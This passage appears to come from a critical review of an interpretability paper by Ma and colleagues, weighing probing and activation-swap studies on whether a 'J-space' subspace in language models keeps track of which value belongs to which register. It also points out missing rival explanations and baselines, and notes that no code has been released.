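Other findings about J-space make the equivalence doubtful. A code for registers has to record which value belongs to which register, since A=3 and B=5 involves the same numbers as A=5 and B=3. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar distinction with sentences in which, for example, a doctor treats a nurse or a nurse treats a doctor. In three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, linear probes on the full state at the end of the sentence identified who did what with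 97.5 to 98.9 per cent accuracy. Probes on the J-space part alone scored 57.3 to 58.7 per cent, slightly below probes on a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

The high scores apply only to word pairs that appeared in the probes' training data. On new pairs, probes at this position scored below chance even with the full state. J-space does matter for such distinctions in at least one model. When Dawlah and colleagues removed its ten most active directions at the token for one of the two people, one of the three models became specifically worse at saying who did what.

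*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a starker result for Llama-3.1-8B. Swapping the whole state at the position where the model makes its decision cut its acceptance rate from 0.467 to 0. Swapping everything except the J-space part had the same effect, while swapping only the J-space part left the rate between 0.450 and 0.467.

These studies don't directly contradict the comparison, because they use different models and tasks from those of Ma and colleagues. But if J-space loses the link between a register and its value, an equivalent code could not reliably support "report B", so a shared code that keeps the link is probably not equivalent to J-space. A transplant that exchanges the values of A and B would test this.

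### Missing rivals and baselines

The shared code outperformed three alternatives on twenty operations per family. The operations belong to a few basic types, such as querying, comparing and updating, so the held-out ones may closely resemble those in training. Ma and colleagues limit their claim to the operations and codes they tested.

The tasks also favour sharing. In a register program, the values of a few registers determine the correct response to every operation, so a single code containing those values is enough. In an open conversation, the next request could concern almost any detail of the text, so 64 numbers are much less likely to be enough.

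The supplement discusses several rival explanations that the researchers didn't test. The model could have one code for each task family, with small additions for each operation. It could use a series of codes at successive layers, or keep duplicate codes that compensate for each other when one is blocked. A nonlinear code might also need fewer numbers. The family-level code is a particularly serious rival because transplants work better within a family than across families. Ma and colleagues consider a hierarchy of codes the most defensible interpretation of that difference.

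The experiment should also run the same competition on text features and on the states of an untrained model. Hidden states almost surely preserve the whole prompt, so a shared encoder might win on these too, simply because all the operations depend on the same few facts. The gain in description length would then reflect the tasks more than what the model learned.

The paper links to no code, and as of early October 2026 there appears to be no public release, independent replication or published criticism of it. The supplement gives abbreviated identifiers for the model files and states that a release needs complete ones. Fitting one configuration for Qwen took about 1.8 hours on four A100 chips, so other researchers could repeat at least the compression experiment and measure the missing reference distances.
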